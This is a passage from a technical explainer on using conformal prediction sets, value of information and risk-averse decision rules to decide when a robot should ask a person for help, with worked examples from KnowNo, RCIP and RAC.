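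The guarantee also does not cover execution, which is why KnowNo's kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly. Liu and colleagues calibrate on complete attempts, so their guarantee covers failed movements too. Yuan and colleagues' system asks a person to take over when none of the available movements would work.

Recht argues that if people can correct an action afterwards, it hardly matters whether the prediction set was right. That is much less reasonable when the correction may come too late to prevent harm, as when a metal bowl is already in a running microwave.

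### What the guarantee still offers

Recht also objects that researchers focus on coverage and say too little about whether the sets are useful. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a robot can reach 100% by always asking for help.

The guarantee is an advantage, though, when a designer's model is unreliable. Even with GPT-3.5's distorted scores, KnowNo met its 85% target by asking more often. The conformal method also doesn't require the designer to specify a loss for a wrong action, a penalty for asking or a model of how people answer.

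The guarantee is also easy to check. At Ren and colleagues' speed, labelling 200 new single-step cases would take about 45 minutes. A robot with 85% coverage should miss on about 30 of them, give or take 5. If it missed on 45, the designer would have strong evidence that the tasks had changed and that the robot needed a new cutoff.

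## When do prediction sets and value of information disagree?

A robot can meet its coverage target exactly and still ask when it should act, or act when it should ask. In the cases below, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.20, the cutoff from the small calibration example, and the ask cost is 2. The scores are calibrated and the person answers truthfully, so the mistakes don't come from bad inputs.

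### Harmless ambiguity

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one. Wrongly placing the plastic bowl has a loss of 1, because the food heats just as well in it, while wrongly placing the metal bowl has a loss of 100. Both options pass the cutoff, so the robot asks. But if it placed the plastic bowl without asking, its expected loss would be 0.3. The answer is therefore worth only 0.3, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking.

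Better probabilities would not make this question worthwhile. If q is the probability that the person meant metal, the value of a truthful answer is the smaller of q × 1 and (1 − q) × 100. That value peaks at 0.99, when q is about 99%, so it never reaches 2. A designer who knew the losses could rule the question out without collecting any calibration data. The prediction set depends only on the scores, so it cannot take the losses into account.

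### A rare disaster

Now suppose the robot gives 0.97 to one option and 0.03 to the other, and any mistake loses 1,000. Only the first option passes the cutoff, so the robot acts. Its expected loss from acting is 30, whereas asking would lose only 2 if the answer is truthful. Over 100 such instructions, it would make about three mistakes and lose about 3,000, compared with 200 if it had asked every time. Coverage on these instructions is 97%, so someone checking the robot against a 95% target would find nothing wrong.

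A reader's comment under a 2024 blog post by Jessica Hullman gives a medical example. A chatbot may assign heartburn a higher probability than a heart attack, but the best advice may still be to go to hospital.

If the designer lowered the cutoff to 0.03, the robot would ask, but it would also ask about every other instruction on which a second option scored 3%, including harmless ones. To stop it asking in the harmless case, the designer would have to raise the cutoff above 0.30, so no single cutoff gives the right decision in both cases. A separate cutoff for dangerous options would help, but the designer has to think about losses to decide which options are dangerous.

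### A singleton that is less certain than a pair

Prediction sets can also rank cases in the wrong order of need for help when all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose the robot gives one mug a probability of 0.55 and three others 0.15 each. Only the first mug passes the cutoff, so the robot acts, with a 45% chance of error. If it instead gives one mug 0.75 and another 0.25, both pass and it asks, although its chance of error is only 25%.

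If the answer to "which mug?" would resolve the robot's uncertainty in both cases, no loss L from choosing the wrong mug and penalty c for asking can justify both decisions. Acting in the first case makes sense only if 0.45 × L is at most c, and asking in the second makes sense only if 0.25 × L is more than c, but these conditions can't both hold. When L is 6, the robot gets both decisions wrong.

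| Probabilities | Loss from a mistake | What the robot does | Value of an answer | Better choice | Avoidable loss per 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1 or 100 | Asks | 0.3 | Act | 170 |
| 0.97, 0.03 | 1,000 | Acts | 30 | Ask | 2,800 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 6 | Acts | 2.7 | Ask | 70 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 6 | Asks | 1.5 | Act | 50 |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes set size as a statistical rule for seeking help and contrasts it with an uncalibrated confidence threshold. The two rules do differ in where the cutoff comes from, but a plain confidence threshold of 0.67 would get the last two rows of the table right.

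The reversal requires a cutoff below 0.5, so that a second option can pass. Above 0.5, at most one option can pass and the robot asks when none does, so the rule is identical to a confidence threshold. Low cutoffs are common in practice because a weak model or a strict error level lowers the cutoff.

Better reasoning would not remove these errors either. Liu and colleagues' Introspective Planning method improves a language model's reasoning before calibration so that the robot asks fewer unnecessary questions. This should help when the robot is unsure about something it could have worked out. But the probabilities in the table are already accurate, and the robot still chooses wrongly in every row.

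### Fewer questions instead of shorter lists

KnowNo keeps its prediction sets small on average, but this does not guarantee fewer questions. In its simulations, instructions with unclear numbers produced slightly smaller sets than instructions with missing directions (an average of 2.17 options against 2.23), yet the robot asked for help more often when the numbers were unclear. These were different tasks, so the comparison shows only that average set size does not determine how often the robot asks for help.

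Ren and colleagues left the goal of producing more singletons to future work, and Wang, Sun and Dobriban took it up in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*. Vovk and his co-authors had described the criterion in 2005, but Wang and his colleagues knew of no practical method that aimed at it. Theirs starts from the problem of minimising the following sum while keeping the required coverage:

share of sets with more than one option + λ × average set size

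For a robot, the first term is the help rate, as long as empty sets are rare. The number λ sets how much each extra option on the list adds to the person's burden.

To build a score from this, the method considers one instruction at a time and looks for the set S that minimises:

(1 if S has more than one option, otherwise 0) + λ × |S| − η × Σ_{y in S} p(y)

Here |S| is the number of options in the set, and η is a reward for each unit of probability that the set includes. When η is zero, the best set is empty. As η rises, the best set grows, adding the most probable options first. Each option's nonconformity score is the value of η at which it enters the set. Calibration then finds q̂ as before, and the robot keeps every option whose score is at most q̂. Only the score has changed, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

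With λ at zero, the first option adds nothing to the sum, so it enters immediately with a score of 0. A second option adds 1, and any further ones add nothing more, so all the others enter together at a score of 1/(1 − p). The robot therefore either acts on its top option or lists everything, and it asks when:

p ≤ 1 − 1/q̂

This is a confidence threshold, with q̂ replacing the L/c of the value-of-information rule. Suppose the model's top option is wrong in 4 of 19 calibration cases, at confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Those cases score 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the other 15 score 0. At an error level of 10%, q̂ is the 18th smallest score, which is 5, so the robot asks whenever its confidence is 0.8 or lower. In effect, it treats a mistake as five times as bad as a question, regardless of how the designer would weigh them.

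As λ grows, the method turns into KnowNo's rule. Suppose the designer gradually tightens the error level for the two mug instructions. If λ is below two thirds, the robot starts asking about the instruction with a confidence of 0.55 first, but if λ is above two thirds, it starts with the one at 0.75, which is the wrong order.

Wang and his colleagues tested the method on a standard set of four-option exam questions, using the probabilities that a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each answer letter. They set a 95% target and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. All three versions in the table reached the target.

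| Version | Average options per set | Sets with more than one option |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo's score (very large λ) | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Intermediate λ | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| λ = 0 | 2.63 | 54.4% |

If each of these sets came from an instruction to a robot, the robot would ask about 13 fewer questions per 100 instructions with λ = 0 than with KnowNo's score. Its sets would be slightly larger on average, which matters little with four or five options but a great deal with many. On photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the λ = 0 sets averaged about 249 labels, compared with 2.3 for KnowNo's score. An intermediate λ avoids such large sets while keeping part of the reduction in questions.

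In the λ = 0 version, a full list always includes the correct answer, so all the misses, about 5% of cases, fall among the 45.6% in which the model answers alone. Its unaided error rate is therefore about 11%. With KnowNo's score, the model answers alone in only 32.5% of cases, so the same 5% of misses could put its unaided error rate as high as about 15%.

None of these versions uses a loss, so with the 0.8 threshold from the example, the robot would still ask when the ambiguity is harmless and act despite a small chance of disaster.

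### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues explain why a prediction set is usually less useful than the probabilities behind it. They judge a signal by how much it would lower an ideal decision-maker's expected loss, which is the value of information applied to a model's output instead of a person's answer. Calibrated probabilities score highest because they are all this decision-maker needs to find the best action. Anyone with the probabilities and the cutoff can work out the set, so the set adds no information and usually loses some.

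Suppose that for half of a robot's instructions, the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.79 and the metal bowl 0.21, and for the other half the probabilities are reversed. The prediction set contains both bowls every time. If nobody is home to answer and a wrong choice loses 100, a robot given only the set has even odds of choosing the wrong bowl, so its expected loss is 50. A robot given the probabilities can pick the likelier bowl, which reduces the expected loss to 21.

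KnowNo avoids part of this problem because the person who receives the list knows which bowl they meant, whereas a doctor who receives a list of possible diagnoses does not know which one is right. For KnowNo, the missing information matters earlier, when the robot decides whether to ask. If the robot knew only that its set contained one option, and took 85% coverage to mean a 15% chance of error, it would expect to lose 15 by acting on a bowl worth 100. With an ask cost of 2, it would ask about every instruction.

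Calibrated probabilities are accurate relative to what the model has seen, and the decision-maker may know more. For a language model that reads only the instruction, 0.7 might be a calibrated probability for the plastic bowl. If the robot's camera has just recorded the person filling the metal bowl with soup, the robot should not act on that 0.7. Hullman and colleagues show that trusting a calibrated model over better private information can raise the loss. Trusting a prediction set built from that model's scores can also raise it.

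### Ways to use a set

When a robot or an expert has to choose from a set without asking, the best way to choose is unclear. Hullman and colleagues list several strategies. In their example, three possibilities have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set contains only the second and third. Suppose the three possibilities are a red, a blue and a green mug, in that order. Bringing the blue mug to someone who wanted the green one loses 60, bringing the green mug to someone who wanted the blue one loses 40, and every other mistake loses 50.

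| Strategy | Red | Blue | Green | Mug to bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the set and use the prior | 50% | 33% | 17% | Red |
| Use the set to check the prior | 5% | 63% | 32% | Blue |
| Treat the options in the set as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% | Green |
| Guard against the worst case in the set | – | – | – | Green |

The second strategy scales the prior so that the two mugs in the set share 95% and the red one gets 5%. This treats the coverage rate, which is an average over many sets, as if it applied to this particular set. In a variant, the decision-maker also gives some weight to options that resemble those in the set, such as a teal mug when the set contains a blue one. The third strategy suits people who round small probabilities down to zero. The fourth needs no probabilities, and Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that it is optimal for one kind of risk-averse agent.

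Two better strategies use Bayes' rule. A decision-maker who knows how the full details of each case relate to the outcome can ignore the set, because it adds no information. One who knows only the sets can record which option was right each time a particular set appeared. If red was right in 5 of 100 such cases, blue in 35 and green in 60, the green mug is the best choice. No strategy that uses only the set can do better, and the calculation does not use the coverage rate. The record is hard to build, though, because five options can form 32 different sets and each needs enough past cases.

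Hullman and colleagues can rank these two strategies above the rest, with the one that has full knowledge of the details in first place. They cannot rank the others, even against ignoring the set. A person may therefore make worse decisions with a prediction set than without one. Good proved that free information never hurts, but only for agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so his proof does not rule this out.

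Experiments suggest that people use sets in several of these ways. In an image-labelling study from Jessica Hullman's lab, some participants chose a label and then checked whether the set contained it. Others looked at the set first and considered only the labels in it. The study compared a 95% conformal set with the model's top guess or top ten guesses, each shown with its probability. Hullman reports that on familiar kinds of images, the sets offered little advantage and sometimes lowered accuracy. On altered images unlike the training data, people were slightly more accurate with sets, even though some sets held more than 100 labels. The largest difference was about 4 percentage points.

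Conformal sets did better in a preregistered trial, where people labelled more accurately with them than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. A co-author described the result in a comment under Jessica Hullman's earlier post. Conformal sets grow when the model is unsure, so their length gives people information about its uncertainty that a fixed length can't. The result is compatible with the finding from Hullman's lab, which compared conformal sets with probabilities rather than with other lists.

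### The case for using sets anyway

Calibrated probabilities are much harder to obtain than coverage. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2021 result that the number of cases needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of options. For example, suppose a designer rounds every probability to the nearest tenth and checks each possible combination against past cases. There are 11 combinations with two options, 1,001 with five, and 92,378 with ten. KnowNo's 400 cases would average less than one per combination for five options, but they are enough for conformal calibration, which only has to find one number, the cutoff.

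This is a good reason to distrust a full set of probabilities, but deciding whether to ask rarely requires all of them. When every mistake is equally bad and one answer resolves the uncertainty, the decision depends only on the top option's probability. The designer can then sort the 400 cases into ten bins of about 40, which is enough for a rough check. Hullman and colleagues also note that the expected calibration error caps how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting imperfect probabilities, though the cap is loose.

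Rough probabilities are often good enough when the losses are extreme. In the rare-disaster case, asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%, so the robot's 3% estimate could be 15 times too high without changing the decision. A conformal rule with an error level of 0.2% would need at least 499 calibration cases before it could rule out any option. The probability estimate is most useful when it is far from the 0.2% break-even point. If the true chance of disaster were close to 0.2%, either method would need thousands of cases to determine whether asking is worthwhile.

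A designer may also prefer sets because nobody can say what the losses are. Hullman and colleagues note that recent methods for building losses into prediction sets take those losses as given, and call for better ways to elicit them from people. Choosing an error level instead of specifying losses still implies a weight for mistakes relative to questions, and that weight depends on the workload.

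When people disagree about the losses, probabilities can be more useful than a set. The reader who raised the heartburn example under Jessica Hullman's post also describes two people on probation. A model gives the first a 10% chance of a violent offence and an 80% chance of a non-violent one. For the second, the chances are 20% and 5%. If a violent offence counts as 5 times as bad as a non-violent one, the first person is the greater risk, with a score of 1.3 against 1.05. If it counts as 10 times as bad, the second person is the greater risk, with a score of 2.05 against 1.8. The ranking switches at a weight of 7.5. Two officials who disagree about the weight can use the probabilities to check whether their disagreement affects the decision, which they couldn't do with only a list of possible offences.

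## Can the guarantee cover losses and utilities rather than only the right answer?

Conformal prediction counts every prediction set that misses the right option the same, whether the miss leads to a cold lunch or a fire. Researchers have since extended the guarantee to losses and utilities that the designer specifies. Some methods limit the average loss, and others limit the chance that the outcome is worse than a stated level. The two kinds of limit can lead to different decisions about when to ask for help.

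### A budget for the average loss

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) replaced the limit on misses with a limit on the average loss, which lets an answer count as partly wrong. In one test, a model marked the pixels of a medical image that might belong to a polyp in the gut, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels it left out. They set the limit at 10%, calibrated on 1,000 images and checked the result on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model left out an average of 9.87% of a polyp's pixels.

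To apply the method to a robot, the designer starts with the least cautious cutoff and lowers it, which lengthens the sets, until this condition holds:

(L_1 + … + L_N + B) / (N + 1) ≤ budget

Here L_i is the loss on calibration case i at that cutoff, and B is the largest loss possible. B stands in for the loss on the new task, which is still unknown.

Suppose leaving out the right option causes a loss of 100 on a dangerous task and 5 on a harmless one. The designer has 99 calibration cases and wants an average loss of at most 5 per task. The calibration losses can then total at most 400, because (400 + 100) / 100 = 5. That allows 4 dangerous misses or 80 harmless ones, whereas ordinary conformal prediction with a 5% error level would allow 4 misses of either kind. If every miss causes a loss of 1, the condition gives the ordinary conformal cutoff.

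The proof uses exchangeability again. The new task is equally likely to be any of the 100, so a cutoff that keeps the average loss over all 100 within the budget also keeps the expected loss on the new task within the budget. The designer cannot see the loss on the new task, so they assume the largest possible loss, which can only make the cutoff more cautious. This step works only if more caution never increases the loss.

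Larger possible losses require more calibration data. If a miss could lose 1,000 and the budget is 5, the designer needs at least 199 calibration cases, and with exactly 199 the robot must lose nothing on any of them. Like ordinary coverage, this guarantee is an average over calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky set can exceed its budget.

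Counting questions as losses causes a different problem. A more cautious robot makes fewer mistakes but asks more questions, so the total loss can rise with caution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can then fail, with an expected loss close to B whatever the budget. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that cutoff or any more cautious one. If each question counts as a loss of 2, every task would then count as losing at least 2, because the most cautious robot asks about everything. The budget would cover mistakes and questions together, but avoiding a question would not reduce the counted loss.

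*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) later extended the method to losses that can rise as the machine becomes more cautious. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the original assumption and gives a construction that improves on any valid method of this type.

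Keeping the loss within a budget is also different from minimising it. If the robot would lose only 2 per task by asking every time, a budget of 5 lets it lose more than twice as much as it needs to.

### Testing each setting

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the requirement that more caution never increases the loss. For each possible setting of a system, the method tests the hypothesis that the average loss is above the limit. The designer may use the setting if the calibration data provide strong enough evidence against that hypothesis.

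For losses between 0 and 1, one valid measure of that evidence is:

p = exp(−N × [R × ln(R/r) + (1 − R) × ln((1 − R)/(1 − r))])

Here R is the average loss in calibration and r is the limit, with R below r. A small p means that a setting with a true average loss above the limit would rarely have a calibration loss this low. With 400 cases, a limit of 15% and an average loss of 10%, p is about 0.013. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine this formula with a second bound that often gives a smaller p.

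Testing many settings increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by dividing their total error probability, δ, among the thresholds, which in the earlier example allowed at most 10 failures in 100 tasks.

Fixed-sequence testing is less strict. The designer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first that does not pass. The procedure makes an error only if it passes the first bad setting in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ. In Liu and colleagues' example, each threshold could then pass with up to 14 failures.

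With probability 1 − δ, every setting that passes meets the limit, so the designer can choose among them for any other reason, such as asking the fewest questions, without weakening the guarantee. The tested loss could include a penalty for asking, as long as the designer rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. The calibration cases must be independent draws from the tasks the robot will meet, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

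### Merging intentions that lead to the same action

In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) used Learn-then-Test to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their system, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), starts with a list of the person's possible intentions and a model's score for each. A planner then finds the best action for each intention.

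RCIP adds up the scores of all intentions that call for the same action and keeps each action whose total reaches a threshold. If one action is left, the robot takes it. If several are left, it asks what the person intended. If none is left, it stops and the task counts as a failure. A person may want a carrot sorted with the "vegetables" or the "produce", but if both words refer to the same bin, the robot doesn't need to ask which one the person meant.

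Merging removes some of the questions that have no value. For example, the robot putting away leftovers would no longer ask about lunch or dinner. But RCIP would still ask which of two bowls to use when both heat food well, because placing one is a different action from placing the other and RCIP doesn't consider how much the difference matters.

KnowNo adjusts only the cutoff, but the designer can also adjust the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top option. Halving the temperature turns scores of 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.69 and 0.31. The scores change more for some instructions than for others, so two temperatures can give the same failure rate but different help rates.

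### Limits on failures and questions together

A user might tell RCIP to fail on at most 20% of tasks and ask for help on at most 10%. For each combination of threshold and temperature, the system calculates one p-value for the failure limit and another for the help limit. It uses the larger, so a combination passes only if the evidence supports both limits. If no combination passes, the designer learns before deployment that the calibration data cannot support both limits.

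In tasks with several steps, the help limit needs a margin because a wrong action can put the robot in a situation unlike any in the calibration data, where it might ask for help much more often. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the failure limit to the help limit used in testing, and guarantee only the sum. If the failure limit is 15%, the designer has to test for a help limit of 15% to guarantee that the robot asks for help on at most 30% of tasks.

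Limits on failures and help do not determine how many questions are worth asking to avoid a mistake. In the earlier workload of 100 tasks, the robot could ask on 20 tasks and make 3.5 mistakes, or ask on 50 and make 0.5. Both options meet limits of 5% for failures and 50% for help. The second avoids 3 mistakes by asking 30 more questions, so it is better only if a mistake is worse than 10 questions.

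### What happened in the RCIP experiments

The published version of the paper reports four experiments, each calibrated on 400 scenarios with a δ of 0.01. Lidard and colleagues tested 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of tasks with the right plan, followed by the share in which the robot asked for help.

| Task | Target | RCIP | KnowNo | Entropy threshold | Never asks |
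|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways (simulated) | 85% | 86%, 27% | 87%, 58% | 61%, 3% | 59%, 0% |
| Shared house (simulated) | 85% | 86%, 0% | 88%, 58% | 79%, 38% | 61%, 0% |
| Sorting with one arm | 75% | 76%, 87% | 75%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 58%, 0% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 75%, 85% | 75%, 93% | 94%, 88% | 40%, 0% |

In the hallway task, two cars had to reach opposite ends of a room through five narrow hallways, and the robot car did not know which hallway the simulated human driver would choose. Lidard and colleagues repeated it with better models of the driver. RCIP's help rate fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero, while its success rate stayed at 86% or above.

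In the shared house, a simulated four-legged robot and a person collected objects such as soup cans and crackers, and the robot had to stay at least a metre away from the person. This experiment had the largest reduction in help, 58 percentage points. Its most puzzling result is that RCIP had the right plan on 86% of tasks while asking on almost none, compared with 61% for the robot that never asked. Lidard and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of temperature and merging. Changing the temperature does not change which option scores highest, so merging would have to explain most of the gap, but the paper does not report the two effects separately.

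In the sorting tasks, real robot arms placed household items in bins, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, scored the options. The two-arm task shows that a method can meet a fixed target and still miss a better balance between help and failures. RCIP met its 75% success target with help on 85% of tasks. The entropy threshold, which had no guarantee, reached 94% with help on 88%. It asked for help on three more tasks per 100 and failed on 19 fewer, a trade almost any designer would accept. Lidard and colleagues report that RCIP needs less help than the other methods at a given success rate, so a stricter target would probably have served this task better.

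In a March 2024 preprint, which describes an earlier set of three experiments with 500 calibration scenarios, Lidard and colleagues claim that RCIP reduces help by 5–30%. In the published version, they claim 8–58%. The preprint's 5% figure comes from a sorting task and compares RCIP, which asked for help on 95% of tasks, with Simple Set, which asked every time. The reduction against KnowNo was smaller, since KnowNo asked on 96% of tasks. In the house task, the help rate fell from 48% with KnowNo to 34% with RCIP.

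RCIP shares several of KnowNo's limits. It assumes that people can put their intention into words and that this intention appears on the robot's list. Its guarantee also covers plans rather than movements. The robots completed the two-arm task in 67% of 30 trials.

### A guaranteed level of utility

RCIP still counts a failure as a failure, whatever its size. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, build the guarantee around utility instead. They consider an agent that wants to be able to say, "With probability at least 95%, the result will be at least this good." The promised level is a utility certificate. For an agent that sees x, chooses a(x) and promises ν(x), the condition is:

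P(U(θ, a(x)) ≥ ν(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

In finance, an action's value at risk is the highest payoff it reaches with a given probability. Suppose an action loses nothing 97% of the time and 1,000 the other 3%. Its value at risk at an error level of 5% is 0, because it does at least that well more than 95% of the time. At an error level of 1%, it is −1,000.

The probability in the condition is an average over all tasks, as in ordinary coverage. Kiyani and colleagues look for the actions and promises that meet this condition and make the average certificate as high as possible.

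### Why prediction sets are enough for this agent

Suppose the agent has a prediction set with 95% coverage and nothing else. It can choose the action whose worst result over the options in the set is best, a rule called maximin, and promise at least that result. Whenever the set contains the truth, the action does at least as well as promised, so the promise holds at least 95% of the time. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) presents this as a lemma that holds for any set with the required coverage.

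Kiyani and colleagues also prove that no other way of using the set has a better guarantee when the error level is below 50%. The set does not show which of its answers are likely, and the truth could be whichever one is worst for the chosen action.

It might seem that an agent with full probabilities could still do better. The argument against this starts from the best possible policy, with actions a*(x) and promises ν*(x), and builds a set from it:

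C(x) = all θ for which U(θ, a*(x)) ≥ ν*(x)

The set C(x) contains the true outcome exactly when a*(x) yields a utility of at least ν*(x), so the set's coverage is at least 1 − ε. Applying maximin to C(x) guarantees at least ν*(x) for every outcome in the set, because a*(x) is still available and achieves that level. The best policy is therefore a maximin policy for some prediction set.

This is consistent with Hullman and colleagues' finding that probabilities are usually more useful than sets. Their ideal decision-maker maximises expected utility, and Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated probabilities are the right input for such an agent. The result for value at risk applies only to a set designed to take the utilities into account. A set from KnowNo's cutoff has the same guarantee but may lead to a lower certificate.

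### Why one cutoff is not enough

Suppose a robot has to bring a cup before it knows what someone will drink. It assigns a probability of 45% to tea, which needs a large mug, and 30% to espresso and 25% to macchiato, which both need a small cup. To have at least a 50% chance of being right, the robot should bring the small cup, which has a 55% chance. The set of drinks that supports this choice contains espresso and macchiato but not tea, the most likely drink. No cutoff on the scores can produce this set, because any cutoff low enough to include macchiato at 25% also includes tea at 45%.

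The best coverage can also differ from task to task. Kiyani and colleagues define θ(x, t) as the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least t, given what the agent sees. On each task, the agent chooses the coverage t that maximises:

θ(x, t) + β × t

The number β sets how much utility the agent will give up for more coverage. It is the same for every task, and the designer adjusts it until average coverage reaches 1 − ε. The agent then increases coverage where doing so sacrifices little utility and accepts lower coverage where it would sacrifice a lot.

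Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), does this with a model's estimated probabilities:

1. For any β, the model's probabilities and the utilities determine an action, a promise and a prediction set for each case.
2. RAC supposes in turn that each possible outcome of the new case is the true one.
3. For each supposition, it finds the smallest β at which the sets contain the true outcome in at least 1 − ε of all cases, including the new one.
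4. It keeps the outcome if the new case's set contains it at that β.
5. The agent applies maximin to the outcomes that remain.

If the cases are exchangeable, the final set has the required coverage even when the model's probabilities are wrong. A poor model lowers the utility that can be guaranteed, but does not make the guarantee less reliable.

### Chest X-rays and film recommendations

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays. They used the following table of utilities for each condition and action, which they drew up with help from an AI system.

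| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Ordering more tests is the equivalent of asking for help. If the set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utility from testing is 4, compared with 2 for antibiotics or quarantine and 0 for no action, so maximin chooses testing. With these utilities, maximin chooses testing for every set of two or more conditions, which makes it close to KnowNo's rule.

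RAC had the highest certificates at every error level in a comparison that included three ways of building ordinary conformal sets, and it had higher average utility than those three methods. An agent that maximised expected utility with a calibrated model had even higher average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. At an error level of 2%, RAC chose no action for fewer than 10% of these patients, and its average utility was less than 5% below that agent's.

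That argument for caution looks strong largely because of the utilities. Sending a COVID-19 patient home instead of testing them loses 8, while testing a healthy person loses 6. If those are the only two possibilities, an agent that maximises expected utility will send the patient home whenever it is more than 57% sure that they are healthy. If sending a COVID-19 patient home lost 60 instead of 8, the same agent would test anyone with more than a 9% chance of having it. A hospital that considers the missed patients unacceptable could therefore correct the utility table instead of changing the decision rule.

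The second test used film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility of its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. Compared with the expected-utility agent, RAC at an error level of 5% recommended 75% fewer films that the user rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower. Here too, RAC reduced an outcome that the researchers call critical but that has only a small negative utility.

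RAC is easier to justify when the designer distrusts the model's probabilities or wants a guarantee that holds for most individual decisions. It still needs a utility for every outcome. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can be hard to specify, and they leave the effect of wrong ones to future work.

### Asking as an action with a known loss

Kiyani and colleagues do not discuss robots that ask for help, but their framework can treat asking as one more action. The calculations here illustrate this and do not come from their paper. They assume that asking always incurs a loss of 2 and that the robot applies maximin to the prediction sets produced by KnowNo's cutoff of 0.20.

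| | Harmless ambiguity | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Options in the set | Plastic (0.7) and metal (0.3) | One option (0.97) |
| Worst loss in the set from the best unaided action | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from asking | 2 | 2 |
| Maximin over the set | Place the plastic bowl | Act |
| Value of information | Place the plastic bowl | Ask |

Maximin gets the harmless case right. Placing the plastic bowl loses at most 1, so the robot no longer asks for help just because the set has two options. In the rare-disaster case, however, the option with a probability of 0.03 is outside the set, so the calculation leaves out the loss of 1,000.

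Lowering the cutoff to 0.03 would bring that option into the set. The worst loss from acting would then be 1,000, so the robot would ask. It would still place the plastic bowl in the harmless case, so the same cutoff gives the right decision in both. But the robot would also ask when a mistake had a 3% chance and a loss of only 10. The answer would then reduce the expected loss by 0.3, much less than the penalty for asking.

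Sets designed by RAC have a similar blind spot. If all mistakes lose more than 2, acting on the top option promises a loss of 0 with probability p, and asking promises a loss of 2 with certainty. With β as the weight on coverage, asking is better when β − 2 is greater than β × p, or:

p < 1 − 2/β

This is the confidence threshold 1 − c/L with β in place of L. It puts the two mug instructions from the earlier comparison in the right order, which KnowNo's sets did not. But β depends on the error level and the mix of tasks, not on the size of the loss. In the earlier workload, an error level of 5% makes β equal to 5, so the robot would treat a mistake as a loss of 5 even if the actual loss were 1,000.

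The fault is in the objective rather than the prediction sets, because maximising value at risk at a 5% error level ignores how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are.

### Newer methods that look beyond one level

*Risk-Averse Decision Making with Multi-Level Reliability Guarantees* (2026) addresses this weakness by replacing the single guarantee with several, each with its own probability. It shows that the best policy corresponds to a series of nested prediction sets. For example, a designer could require one level of utility in 95% of cases and a lower one in 99%. A disaster with a 3% chance would not break the 95% guarantee, but it would break the 99% one if the loss were large enough, so the robot would have a reason to ask for help. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) instead averages the losses in the worst ε share of outcomes,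 and finds that this still leads to a prediction set with coverage of 1 − ε.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the utility certificate to outcomes that depend on the agent's action. RAC assumes that the agent's choice affects its utility but not the outcome. However, a doctor's choice of treatment can change how the illness develops, and a robot that moves towards one bowl can change which bowl the person asks for.

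The method in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) is the closest of these to value of information. It keeps the coverage guarantee but judges actions by expected loss, so the agent has to consider the probability that the truth is outside the set whenever the losses there could be larger. The paper reports that this matters most when stakes are high and some mistakes are much worse than others.

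A simplified version of the idea allows for a 5% chance, on every instruction, that the truth is outside the set. Acting in the rare-disaster case could then lose up to 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average, so the robot would ask. It would still place the plastic bowl in the harmless case, and it would also act if a mistake outside the set lost only 10. But it would apply the same 5% to an instruction it was 99.9% sure about, so if any mistake lost more than 40, it would ask every time, however clear the instruction was.

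## What do worst-case, regret and tail-risk rules say about asking?

A designer might give up on expected loss for two reasons. The robot may have no reliable probabilities, perhaps because it has just moved to a home unlike any in its calibration data. Or some outcomes, such as a fire, may be so bad that they must not happen at all, and it seems wrong to use an average that lets many small benefits make up for them. Decision theorists have proposed rules for both situations. Some lead a robot to ask far more often than value of information would, and others lead it to act when asking would have been little trouble and the answer useful.

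### One delivery under three rules

Suppose a robot has to deliver a hot meal over a bridge or by a longer road. In dry weather, taking the bridge loses nothing and taking the longer road loses 10, because the food cools. In a storm, both routes are slow, and the bridge is slightly worse. The robot can't see the weather at the far end, but the person waiting there can, and asking them adds a loss of 2. The table shows utilities, which are losses with a minus sign.

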